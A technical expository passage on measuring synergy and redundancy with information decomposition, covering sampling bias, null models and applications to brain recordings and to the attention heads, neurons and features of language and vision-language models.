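In every row, the profile and the total utility each add up to 3, the sum of the elements' separate entropies. Changing how the elements depend on one another moves information between scales without changing this total. A system can have more large-scale coordination only if its elements have less freedom to vary separately.

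Marginal utility suggests a natural stopping rule, which is to add detail until the utility of another bit no longer justifies the effort of describing it. In the second row, if describing a bit takes effort equivalent to 1.5 units of utility, the analyst should describe the copied pair and leave out the independent bit.

Short descriptions are most valuable when elements duplicate one another. One bit fully describes three copies of a bit, but when each of three bits is the XOR of the other two, a one-bit description provides 1.5 bits of information about them. Allen and colleagues extend this to N bits with a single parity constraint, where the marginal utility is N/(N − 1). For twenty bits it is 1.05, barely more than for independent bits, even though each bit is the parity of the other nineteen, a maximally irreducible relationship. By this criterion, the main reason to shorten a description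 is redundancy rather than synergy.

The approach assumes that information matters more when it concerns more elements. This suits a market panic, but not an outcome that depends on one unusual investor. Allen and colleagues let the analyst weight elements differently, for example by weighting banks by their assets. The analyst must then choose the weights to suit the question.

The −1 in the last row is also a problem. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) that adding elements to a system can lower the original profile at large scales. For instance, two independent bits have a profile of 2, 0, 0. Adding their XOR as a third bit changes the profile to 2, 2, −1, so complexity at scale three falls from 0 to −1 even though the system has lost nothing.

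Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam want a profile that extends Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. Under Ashby's law, a system needs at least as many responses as there are situations that require different ones. In the extended version, it needs at least as much complexity as its environment at every scale. They hold that there is no single way to coarse-grain a system, although some ways reflect its structure better than others, so they assign a separate profile to each way of partitioning it.

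Comparing a system with its environment gives a practical reason to prefer one level over another. An education policy set entirely at the national level cannot respond to differences between towns, so it has too little complexity at the local scale if the towns' needs vary independently. Conversely, cities that each set their own trade policy would lack the coordination needed to regulate a national corporation.

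## The third dispute: is synergy rare, and can it be measured in large systems?

Most of the examples so far have two or three elements with known probabilities. A neuroscientist or an economist may study hundreds of elements with limited data. Synergy is hard to measure in such a system, and researchers also disagree about what it means to find it.

A full PID becomes infeasible with only a few elements because the number of pieces grows so quickly. Each piece is defined by which parts of the system provide that information, and if one part provides it, so does any larger part that contains it. *Bits and Pieces* (2020) counts the possible pieces under this rule and finds 166 for four elements, 7,579 for five and 7,828,352 for six. The four irreducibility measures don't require listing every piece, but they still involve parts that contain nearly every element.

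Riedl and Rosas describe four ways round the problem. The first is to calculate only the piece that answers the analyst's question. The second is to use a reduced decomposition, such as a backbone with one number for each group size. The third is to decompose every pair or triplet of elements and combine the results, as some studies of language models do with pairs. A computer can do this for a hundred elements, which form 161,700 triplets, but the method would find nothing in the parity of four bits. The fourth is to calculate only the balance between redundancy and synergy, not the amount of each.

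### O-information

The *O-information* is a popular measure of this balance. It has no target and treats all the variables alike, so synergy here means structure that appears only when several variables are considered jointly. With Aⱼ again standing for all the elements except Xⱼ,

O-information = (n − 2) H(X₁…Xₙ) + Σ [H(Xⱼ) − H(Aⱼ)]

A negative value means that synergy dominates, and a positive value means that redundancy does.

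For two independent fair bits and their XOR, each variable has an entropy of 1 bit. Any two have a joint entropy of 2 bits, and so do all three, because any two determine the third. The O-information is 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1 bit. For three copies of a fair bit, every entropy in the formula is 1 bit, so the O-information is 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1 bit.

Side by side, these two systems have six variables and a joint entropy of 3 bits. Leaving out any one variable doesn't lower the entropy, because the others determine that variable. The O-information is therefore 4 × 3 + 6 × (1 − 3) = 0. Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bias in O-Information Estimation* that independent variables also give zero.

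A second quantity, the *S-information*, distinguishes these cases. It is the sum of the information that each variable has about all the others, so it measures the total structure of either kind.

| System (values in bits) | O-information | S-information |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent bits | 0 | 0 |
| Two bits and their XOR | −1 | 3 |
| Three copies of one bit | 1 | 3 |
| The XOR triple beside the three copies | 0 | 6 |

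Orio, Mediano and Rosas (2023), in *Dynamical noise can enhance high-order statistical structure in complex systems*, show why it helps to calculate both the O-information and the S-information. They simulated rings of 17 cells that turn on or off according to a fixed rule, and at each step they flipped some of the results at random. Under one rule, a moderate amount of noise changed the O-information from positive to negative, which could happen because synergy was created or because redundancy was destroyed. The S-information did not rise, so they conclude that the noise had probably destroyed redundancy. Under another rule both quantities rose, which means that the noise created new structure, most of it redundant.

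### Synergy in random systems

Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Dark Matter* that synergy is the norm in large systems. It could seem rare because researchers have often found it in systems that do something interesting, such as brains, or magnets near a phase transition.

The researchers began with three Gaussian variables, which have three correlations between them. Some combinations are impossible. For example, two variables that both follow a third very closely cannot be strongly negatively correlated with each other. About 63% of the possible combinations, by volume, are synergy-dominated. They then drew larger covariance matrices at random. With eight variables, it took more than 1,000 draws to find one system that was not synergy-dominated.

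For binary variables, they assign random probabilities to all 2ⁿ joint states and prove that the average O-information falls without limit as n grows. If every table of probabilities is equally likely, the average falls by about 0.28 bits for each variable added, according to their formula.

A random table has synergy because its irregularities belong to particular joint states. An analyst who leaves out a variable adds the probabilities in pairs, which partly cancels the irregularities. We can measure how far variables are from independence by subtracting their joint entropy from the sum of their separate entropies. In a large random table, the difference is about 0.61 bits, but it drops to 0.33 bits without one of the variables. Much of the structure, which arose by chance and has no function, is therefore visible only in the whole.

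Liardi and colleagues stress that their systems are synthetic and random, and that nobody yet knows whether synergy dominates as strongly in real systems. Evolution may favour redundancy because redundancy protects organisms against errors. The results also depend on how the random systems are generated. When the researchers evenly varied the interaction strengths in systems of three spins that interact only in pairs, 45% of the systems were synergy-dominated.

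Even so, the finding weakens the common argument that a group of brain regions has a special organisation, or belongs together as a unit, because it is synergy-dominated. For a group of eight regions, synergy dominance is weak evidence of either, since nearly all random covariance matrices of that size are also synergy-dominated. By this standard, a large system dominated by redundancy would be more surprising.

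### Models that miss synergy

*Statistical Dark Matter* also argues that common statistical models hide synergy. Liardi and colleagues prove that the O-information is never negative in a *tree-structured* model, where each variable depends directly on at most one other. In a chain, where each variable depends only on the previous one, the O-information equals the sum of the mutual information between variables two steps apart. For a chain of three fair bits, where each bit after the first copies the previous one correctly nine times out of ten, the O-information is 0.32 bits.

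A tree can't represent XOR because XOR's output depends directly on two inputs. Analysts often prefer trees because a computer can find the best one quickly, whereas finding the best general network is much harder. But an analyst who fits a tree and reports that redundancy dominates hasn't learned this from the data, since no tree could have given the opposite result.

Pairwise models have a milder form of this problem. They reproduce the averages and pairwise correlations in the data and add as little other structure as possible. Every pair in the XOR triple is independent, so a pairwise model fitted to it gives three independent bits, and the S-information falls from 3 bits to zero. Liardi and colleagues fitted pairwise models to random systems of three, six and nine variables. The fitted models had lower S-information and consistently higher O-information than the originals, which points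 to lost synergy. The effect grew with the number of variables. The means and covariances were within 1% of the correct values on average, so poor fitting was not the cause.

### Synergy from pairwise interactions

A pairwise model can still contain some synergy. *Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems* (Caprioglio, Mediano and Berthouze, 2026) works out when this happens. Three Gaussian variables have an O-information of 0.06 bits if every pairwise correlation is 0.4, and −0.30 bits if every pairwise correlation is −0.4.

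Physicists call the second pattern *frustrated*. It resembles three people who each want to avoid the other two but have only two rooms, so at least two must share. Caprioglio and colleagues study a version for larger systems, in which variables form two sets with negative correlations within each set and positive ones between them. They prove that Gaussian systems with this pattern are always synergy-dominated when correlations are weak, and they found no exceptions in simulations with stronger correlations. They also prove that a common type of noisy linear system needs some frustrated interactions to become synergy-dominated, provided it has three variables or is larger with weak interactions.

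The same signs appeared in data on nine exchange rates and in scans of 229 brain regions. Synergy dominated every group of variables in which frustrated triangles outweighed the others.

An analyst therefore cannot infer the mechanism from a synergy score alone. The rule in the XOR triple involves all three variables and cannot be detected from pairwise correlations, so an analyst would need to describe the variables jointly. The Gaussian triple is also synergy-dominated, but an analyst could model it pair by pair because its pairwise correlations specify the whole distribution.

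### Too few samples

So far, the probabilities have been known exactly. In practice, an analyst has to estimate them, and a small sample makes synergy look larger than it is. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two simulated neurons. The experimenter shows one of two stimuli, and each neuron fires between one and four times at random, regardless of the stimulus, so the true information about the stimulus is zero.

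With 100 trials, chance alone will make some responses more common after one stimulus than after the other, and the standard calculation counts these differences as information. The joint response has 16 possible values, compared with 4 for each neuron, so it offers many more opportunities for chance differences. A textbook approximation for the false information is

bias ≈ (responses − 1) × (stimuli − 1) / (2 × trials × ln 2)

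This gives 0.022 bits for each neuron and 0.108 bits for the pair. Subtracting the two single values from the joint one leaves 0.065 bits of apparent synergy minus redundancy, even though the neurons carry no information. With 1,000 trials, this difference falls to 0.006 bits.

Lorenz and colleagues also found far more bias in synergy than in redundancy, across several definitions of PID. The gap widens as the analyst divides the responses into more categories. They developed corrections that removed large amounts of false synergy from estimates based on recordings of mice, monkeys and humans.

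The O-information has the same weakness. Gehlen and colleagues found that, for independent variables, it is severely biased towards synergy when there are fewer observations than possible joint outcomes. Three variables with ten categories each have 1,000 joint outcomes, so a study of 500 people would be too small. Using two categories per variable would reduce the number of outcomes to eight, but this coarse-graining could discard the synergy the analyst is looking for. Gehlen and colleagues' correction only partly removes the bias, so they recommend simulating independent variables with the same sample size and number of categories to see how much false synergy appears.

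### Comparing like with like

Even without sampling error, two systems can be hard to compare if one carries more information than the other. In *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) show this with a target that is the average of two correlated Gaussian sources plus some noise. They change only the amount of noise and calculate redundancy with the MMI rule. At the lowest noise level, the sources carry 2 bits about the target, and 1.12 bits (56%) of that is synergy. With a hundred times as much noise variance, they carry 0.10 bits, and only 26% of that is synergy. The system goes from mostly synergy to mostly redundancy, although the sources relate to each other and contribute to the target exactly as before.

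Dividing by the total information does not solve the problem, because synergy grows faster than the total. Liardi and colleagues instead generate many random systems with the same total information as the real one and decompose each of them. They score the real system by its rank among these, so a synergy score of 0.9 means that it has more synergy than 90% of them.

They applied this to recordings of brain activity from people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin, and to recordings from the same studies' placebo sessions. For each person, they repeatedly chose ten of 90 brain regions, split them into two groups and decomposed the information that the groups' past carried about their joint future.

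| Synergy under the drugs, compared with placebo | Result |
|---|---|
| In bits | Lower for all three drugs |
| As a share of total information | No consistent change |
| Ranked against random systems with the same total | Higher for all three drugs |

These drugs reduce the absolute amount of synergy, as the first row shows. They also reduce the total information, and the remaining synergy is higher than expected for that total.

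The ranking also made estimates based on competing definitions of redundancy agree more closely. The researchers repeated the analysis with a second definition and compared the two estimates of how much each person's synergy changed. Across the three drugs, the correlations between the estimates ranged from −0.44 to 0.22 when the researchers divided by the total, and from 0.69 to 0.79 when they used the ranking. Only the improvement for psilocybin was statistically significant.

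The ranking depends on the choice of random systems. Liardi and colleagues used random linear systems, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what a biologically realistic comparison would be. The method also takes the measured total as given, so an analyst with few samples still has to correct that total for bias.

### Two averages that avoid the first dispute

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, propose two summaries that require neither a full PID nor a choice of redundancy measure. An earlier version of the paper called them Shannon invariants. Unlike the O-information, they have a target:

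average redundancy = Σ I(Xⱼ;Y) / I(X₁…Xₙ;Y)

average vulnerability = Σ [I(X₁…Xₙ;Y) − I(Aⱼ;Y)] / I(X₁…Xₙ;Y)

The sum in the first formula counts some information repeatedly, which made whole-minus-sum fail but is useful here. Dividing the sum by the total gives the average number of elements that can each provide a given bit on their own. The second formula gives the average number of elements that are each needed to obtain a given bit. For ten elements, the formulas require only 21 values of mutual information, and the results are the same under any PID that satisfies the basic equations.

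| System | Average redundancy | Average vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one bit | 2 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 2 |
| Parity of three bits | 0 | 3 |
| The same with an irrelevant fourth coin | 0 | 3 |
| Two separate bits | 1 | 1 |
| Shared letter plus XOR | 1 | 1 |

The irrelevant coin, which reduced IbAp to zero, makes no difference here. But the last two rows are identical, even though one system has no joint information and the other has one bit. Gutknecht and colleagues give a similar example in which the shared letter and the XOR involve separate pairs of elements. Calculating the averages for each pair reveals the difference, but the analyst has to know which elements to separate. Trying every subset would lose the speed that makes the method attractive.

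Vulnerability can predict what happens when an element fails. Gutknecht and colleagues trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, then silenced one neuron at a time. Neurons whose removal lost more information also tended to cause larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Training a layer with a randomly chosen neuron switched off at each step cut its vulnerability about a hundredfold. Silencing a neuron in that layer lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with between 2.8% and 16.9% in the ordinary networks.

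They also analysed an image-compression network with up to 2,048 units in a layer, where a full PID would be impossible. The vulnerability was approximately zero in every convolutional layer, but this may reveal little about how the layers are organised. If every training image produces a different pattern of activity, and the patterns still differ when ignoring any one unit, no unit is essential for identifying the image. The method calculates few quantities, but each involves nearly all the elements, so it does not remove the need for data.

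In recordings from 54 healthy adults, Gutknecht and colleagues treated each of 62 brain regions in turn as the target and the other 61 as sources. The average redundancy was 2.88 and the average vulnerability was 0.55, so most of the information that regions receive appears highly redundant. But to analyse so many regions, they assumed linear relationships and Gaussian noise. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Gaussian models fitted to more complicated data lost synergy, so these figures may make the brain look more redundant than it is.

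## Inside language models: which unit to study

Researchers can read every number inside a language model, but they have no agreed list of its parts like the atlases that brain-scan researchers can use to define regions.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of *neurons* (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which processes each token separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which later layers take as input. In a mixture-of-experts model, several smaller networks called *experts* replace the single MLP block, and the model uses only a few of them for each token.

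An analyst can use the neuron, the attention head, the expert or the layer as the unit of study. Learned features and circuits are also candidates, but the analyst has to find them first because they are not built into the model's design. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) says that an analysis is "doomed" if it starts from the wrong units. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey, says that researchers often leave their units undefined, and calls for standard tests for comparing different kinds of unit.

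### Neurons, features and circuits

Early studies of image networks found single neurons that responded to recognisable visual concepts. But many neurons are *polysemantic*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds strongly to two distinct concepts and affects the model's behaviour in connection with both when its activation is changed. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns.

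A single neuron is a doubtful unit of analysis when it responds to more than one concept, as a small example shows. Suppose two neurons can each be on or off, and four equally common concepts correspond to the four combinations. Each neuron is then on for two of the concepts. If the target is whether the concept for "both on" is present, the neurons form an AND gate. Together they carry 0.811 bits about the target, while each alone carries only 0.311. If the analyst instead describes the network with one variable for each concept, a single variable carries all 0.811 bits and no other variable is needed. Irreducibility depends on which elements the analyst chooses, so it cannot be used to decide which description is right.

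Most researchers now look for *features*, which are usually directions in the space of activations, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. A common tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Autoencoders do not all arrive at the same dictionary, so features are not an obvious choice of unit. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that the dictionaries are incomplete. When they trained further autoencoders on the dictionaries themselves, many features broke down into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary. They suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, unless someone finds a better method. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026)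 likewise calls features underdetermined, because the same activity can be divided up in more than one way.

A *circuit* is a part of the network that performs a particular function, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. Its nodes can be heads, neurons or features, so an analyst who chooses circuits must still choose a smaller unit. The circuit also depends on the inputs used to find it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares copying circuits found with different sets of inputs and reports that they differ but share a core. In the model Pythia-1.4B, the core included all 25 heads that showed the standard attention pattern for copying.

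Researchers continue to propose other units. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) suggests using subspaces, each holding a group of related features. Different features are active on different inputs, so circuits built from features change with the input, while a division into subspaces does not. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* favours units that combine a "filler", such as a word, with the role it plays. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defends the use of neurons, arguing that circuits need only a small share of them. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers use the word "feature" for a neuron, a direction, a dictionary entry or a circuit node, and this reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

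### How many neurons must an observer read together?

Information decomposition can at least test whether single neurons are enough for a given target. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, ask how many neurons an observer has to read at once, on average, to get a piece of information about the correct label. For each PID piece, they take the smallest number of neurons that provides it. If the piece is available either from neuron 1 and neuron 2 jointly or from three others jointly, that number is 2. They then average these numbers, weighting each by the information in its piece:

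C = Σ (information in the piece × smallest number of neurons) / I(X₁…Xₙ;Y)

They call C the *representational complexity*. It should be 1 if single neurons provide everything, and n if every piece requires all n neurons.

| How the neurons encode the label | C |
|---|---|
| Four labels, with a separate neuron for each | 1 |
| Four labels as two binary digits, with two neurons for each digit | 1.21 |
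| Sixteen labels as four binary digits | 1.67 |
| XOR of two neurons with eight levels each | 1.89 |
| Parity of three neurons with eight levels each | 2.83 |

The second value looks odd because each digit is available from a single neuron. It results from Ehrlich and colleagues' use of shared exclusions, which gives two independent bits 0.415 bits of redundancy about a target that copies them. The equations then also give 0.415 bits of synergy, so C = (1.585 × 1 + 0.415 × 2) / 2 = 1.21. With Griffith and Koch's rule, C would be exactly 1. The effect is larger for XOR with two plain binary neurons. Neither neuron gives any information alone, but their redundancy is −0.585 bits, which leaves only 0.415 bits of synergy and a C of 1.42. The table's XOR comes closer to 2 because its neurons have eight levels.

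Ehrlich and colleagues applied the measure to a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave three successive layers only five neurons each, because a full PID is infeasible for six. They also restricted each neuron to eight activation levels during both training and analysis. Without such a limit, nearly every image would produce its own pattern of activity, and each layer would trivially carry all the information about the label.

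Over 20 training runs, C fell as training went on and was lower in later layers. The final layers of a larger network that classifies photographs showed the same trend after an initial plateau, and C ended close to 1. An analyst could therefore read the neurons in these layers almost one at a time for this target. However, the layer-by-layer trend depends on the measure. An earlier score by Reing and colleagues, based on ordinary conditional entropy, stayed higher in the same digit network and did not fall from one layer to the next.

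Larger layers call for a shortcut. Analysing a random sample of five neurons fails in both directions. It misses any synergy that involves more than five neurons, and it can count information as synergistic that a neuron outside the sample provides alone. Ehrlich and colleagues prefer to combine neurons into joint variables. They call this coarse-graining, though it is really grouping. If each group has d neurons, they prove that

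C of the groups ≤ C of the neurons ≤ d × C of the groups

When the groups are pairs, a grouped value of 1.2 means the true value is between 1.2 and 2.4, which is still informative. But a language model's layer can have thousands of neurons, and dividing them into five groups would make the upper limit hundreds of times the lower one.

### Synergy while a network learns

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, tracked synergy during *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, starts quite suddenly to answer new ones correctly. Their network had one hidden layer of 250 neurons and learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. At each stage of training, they merged similar neurons into ten clusters. They then calculated the O-information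 for all 1,013 combinations of two or more clusters and recorded the most synergistic and the most redundant.

At first, redundancy was high and synergy low. Synergy then rose as redundancy fell. With a weak penalty on large weights, both fell for a time and rose again before the network generalised. With a stronger penalty, generalisation directly followed the rise in synergy. As accuracy on new examples improved, synergy fell back and redundancy increased, perhaps because the network was discarding interactions that were no longer needed. Networks with very strong penalties had less synergy early on and never grokked, so Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy might predict grokking. They add that this needs to be tested on more models and with proper statistical tests.

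Clauw and colleagues also trained the most synergistic part of the network with all the other neurons set to zero. With the stronger penalty, this part grokked in fewer steps than the whole network. But the neurons outside it did not do much worse when trained the same way, so synergy was not a clear guide to which neurons mattered. Clauw and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

The choice of units probably affected the result. Merging similar neurons removes duplicates, which shifts the balance towards synergy, as happened when Varley and Hoel merged equivalent nodes. The entropy estimates also relied on a Gaussian approximation, which can miss interactions that do not show up between pairs of variables. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), a later study of grokking, lists this work as the information-theoretic approach to the subject.

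Synergy rose before generalisation in this network, while representational complexity mostly fell during training in the networks of Ehrlich and colleagues. The results are compatible because the O-information is calculated without a target variable, and representational complexity concerns only information about the label. Neurons can therefore become more interdependent while the label becomes easier to read from each one.

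### A synergistic core in the middle layers

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues published *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, a study of synergy in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and in DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model. Their units of analysis were attention heads, or experts in DeepSeek's case.

Each model answered 60 prompts, ranging from correcting a sentence's grammar to writing a poem about a desert. For each of the 100 tokens in an answer, the researchers recorded the size of every head's output. A head's output is a list of numbers, and its size is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. This gave a series of 100 values for each head on each prompt.

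They then used ΦID to decompose the information that each pair of heads carries about its own next values. They measured synergy as the part that goes from synergy to synergy, and redundancy as the part that goes from redundancy to redundancy. They averaged each measure over all pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads by each average, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank to get a *synergy-redundancy rank*. The heads that scored highest were mostly in the middle layers, while the early and late layers ranked as redundant. DeepSeek's experts showed the same pattern.

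To check whether the pattern comes from the architecture, the researchers used Pythia-1B, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually, so the model must have learned it. The researchers also treated the heads as a network, where the strength of each link was the synergy or redundancy between two heads. The synergy network had short routes between heads, while the redundancy network divided into clusters. Andrea Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in human brain scans, where synergy is highest in regions associated with complex thought and redundancy is highest in those that handle the senses and movement.

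These findings were only observational, so the researchers also intervened. In one test, they switched heads off one after another and measured how far the model's next-token predictions diverged from those of the intact model. Both versions were given the text that the intact model had written, which kept early differences from accumulating. Switching off the most synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than switching heads off in random order in all four models tested. In another test, the researchers added random noise to a quarter of the heads and gave the model mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic heads and least when they added it to the most redundant ones.

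For the last experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half. They ran each version five times. With supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the best scores on MATH. The gap in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation between runs, was about 1.4 against the random half and 5.0 against the redundant half.

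To explain the contrast, they cite evidence that supervised training encourages memorisation and reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. They expect generalisation to depend on synergy. Riedl and Rosas go further, describing the core as causally necessary for abilities that require integration. Rosas is an author of both papers, so their account is not an independent assessment.

### Does the core depend on how they measured it?

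The norm discards the direction of a head's output. Outputs of (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have a norm of 5, though they push the residual stream in opposite directions. If a head used one to signal "yes" and the other to signal "no", its norm would be the same in both cases and the signal would be missed. Taking the norm coarse-grains each head's output, and merging states can raise or lower synergy, so synergy between norms may be a poor guide to synergy between outputs. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification.

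The ranking also only compares heads with one another. A head with 0.1 bits of synergy and 1 bit of redundancy would rank first if every other head had less synergy and more redundancy. The finding that middle layers are more synergistic than the others therefore does not establish that synergy outweighs redundancy in them.

The choice of redundancy rule also matters, and sources differ on which one the study used. Its methods section gives I_min, while Riedl and Rosas report MMI. The two rules can give different amounts of synergy, as they did for the traffic light, but a more serious problem is that both can find synergy between parts that don't interact. In the earlier example of two coins left on a table, either rule gives a synergy-to-synergy piece of 2 bits, which is all the information the coins carry about their future. The redundancy-to-redundancy piece is zero, and the rest of ΦID's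 16 pieces cancel out. Two heads whose norms change slowly and independently would therefore look strongly synergistic. An analyst could test for this by pairing each head with one recorded during a different answer, where no interaction is possible. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such comparison.

Studying pairs of heads can also miss interactions among three or more, as Riedl and Rosas point out. In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) examined triplets in BERT, GPT-2 and other models, and concluded that they are redundant. But this evidence is weak, because estimates like his depend mainly on the sample size. He used 500 examples, and the mutual information between pairs of BERT heads was almost always 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. That is the highest value 500 examples can produce, and it arises when each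 head gives a different reading for every example. The GPT-2 values were between 5.4 and 6.2, also near that maximum.

The meaning of "synergy" can vary between papers. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) sorts the heads of models that process images and text into types, including "synergy heads", mainly by how much they respond to each kind of input. It states that its synergy score is not a true measure of synergy and can be negative.

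### Were the right heads compared?

Damaging the heads ranked highest for synergy does more harm than damaging random or redundant heads, whether or not the synergy values are accurate. But the highest-ranked heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads come from every layer and the redundant heads are mostly in the early and late layers. The comparison may therefore show only that damage to the middle layers is worse. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe no controls matched by layer, and they cite earlier studies that disagree about how much the middle layers matter.

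*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compared a set of copying heads in a 160-million-parameter model with 200 control sets of similar heads from the same layers. Intervening on the selected heads had an effect of 1.092, while the effects for the control sets ranged from −0.023 to 0.056. The choice of layer cannot explain a gap that large.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used the same kind of control on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. She chose the five heads whose removal most harmed performance on a copying task and retested them on new examples. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. Whether the heads were specific to copying was much less clear. Removing them also harmed performance on arithmetic, and the difference between the two tasks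 was not statistically significant in either the first run (p = 0.078) or a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

Huang also found that a natural way to write the code for switching off one head removes part of every head's output, because it deletes a slice of the layer's output after the heads have been mixed together. The effects measured this way had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two methods had no heads in common among their top five.

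The fine-tuning result has the same gap in its controls, because training the redundant half largely means training the early and late layers. The large values of g may also reflect small differences in accuracy. A g of 5.0 could mean a difference of one percentage point if the runs typically vary by a fifth of a point. For each run, the researchers reported the best of several checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the same benchmark. This inflates all the scores, especially those that fluctuate most. For supervised training, finding no significant difference in five runs does not show that the choice of heads is irrelevant. The two kinds of training also used different datasets, which may partly explain the contrast between them.

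A simple matched experiment would compare the most synergistic heads in each layer with an equal number of less synergistic heads from the same layer whose outputs are similar in size. If damaging the most synergistic heads still did more harm, synergy would predict importance beyond what the layer already predicts.

### Ranking units is not choosing them

Even if the core survived all these tests, that would not show that the attention head is the right unit. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues chose heads and experts in advance, by analogy with brain regions, and ranked them. They did not ask whether neurons, features or whole layers would describe the same model better. They also left out the MLPs, which contain a large share of a model's parameters. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) includes MLP outputs, attention outputs and combinations of the two, but it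 relies on MMI and also fixes its units beforehand.

The study also doesn't show that an analyst should treat the core as one joint unit. A head's score is averaged over its pairings with all the other heads, so a head can belong to the core because of its synergy with heads outside the core. To find out which heads belong together, the analyst would have to compare particular groups, as IbDp does, with a specific target such as the next token. The study's targets are the next norms of the two heads in each pair, which are several steps removed from the model's output.

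An analyst could compare units by keeping the target and prompts fixed and changing only the description. This would involve measuring how much information about the next token is irreducible when the elements are heads, then repeating the measurement with features from the same layers. A lower value for features would mean that studying them one at a time misses less than studying heads one at a time. The two descriptions would also have to carry similar amounts of information in total, because discarding the difficult parts can make a description look reducible.

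### Images and text as the parts

The choice of unit is easier when the research question already specifies the parts. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) decomposes the information that an image and a written question carry about a model's answer. A model that combines the two should show synergy, while one that guesses from the question's wording should show unique information in the text.

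They tested 26 models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks. To find out what each model would answer from the text alone, they replaced its internal representation of the image with noise of a similar scale, and they replaced the text in the same way to test the image alone. They calculated synergy with Griffith and Koch's rule. Estimating it for such large inputs requires training additional neural networks.

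| Benchmark | Correlation of synergy with accuracy | Correlation of synergy with the accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general visual reasoning) | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| POPE (hallucination) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot (hallucination) | 0.36, not significant | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA (medical images) | 0.43 | 0.40 |

These are rank correlations across the 26 models. On the first two benchmarks, models with more synergy were more accurate and lost more accuracy when Xiu and colleagues removed the image. On the other two, these correlations were weaker and the text provided more unique information, presumably because the questions depend more on knowledge the model already has. Model families also differed consistently. For example, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 relied more on synergy, while Gemma 3 relied more on the text.

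The main result does not depend on resolving the dispute over redundancy. Xiu and colleagues also report redundancy minus synergy, which ordinary mutual information determines without any extra rule. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.76 on MMBench and −0.70 on POPE, close in size to the correlations for synergy but opposite in sign. The researchers describe these relationships as associations rather than causal mechanisms. Their method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it does not cover free writing.

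They also looked inside some of the models by converting each layer's output directly into a prediction. Synergy between image and text usually appeared in the middle-to-late layers, dipped, and then jumped at the final layer, but in the synergistic-core study the last layers ranked as redundant. Both results can be true of the same model, because one study concerns how two inputs determine an answer and the other concerns how the activity of two heads changes over time. The location of synergy therefore depends on which parts and which target the analyst chooses.

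When Xiu and colleagues retrained the LLaVA-1.5 model, synergy stayed low during the first stage, which only aligns images with text. It rose in the second stage, when the model learned to follow instructions about images.

### Testing a description by intervention

In *Causal abstraction*, the researcher chooses units by first proposing an algorithm that the network might be using, then looking for parts of the network that behave like the algorithm's variables.

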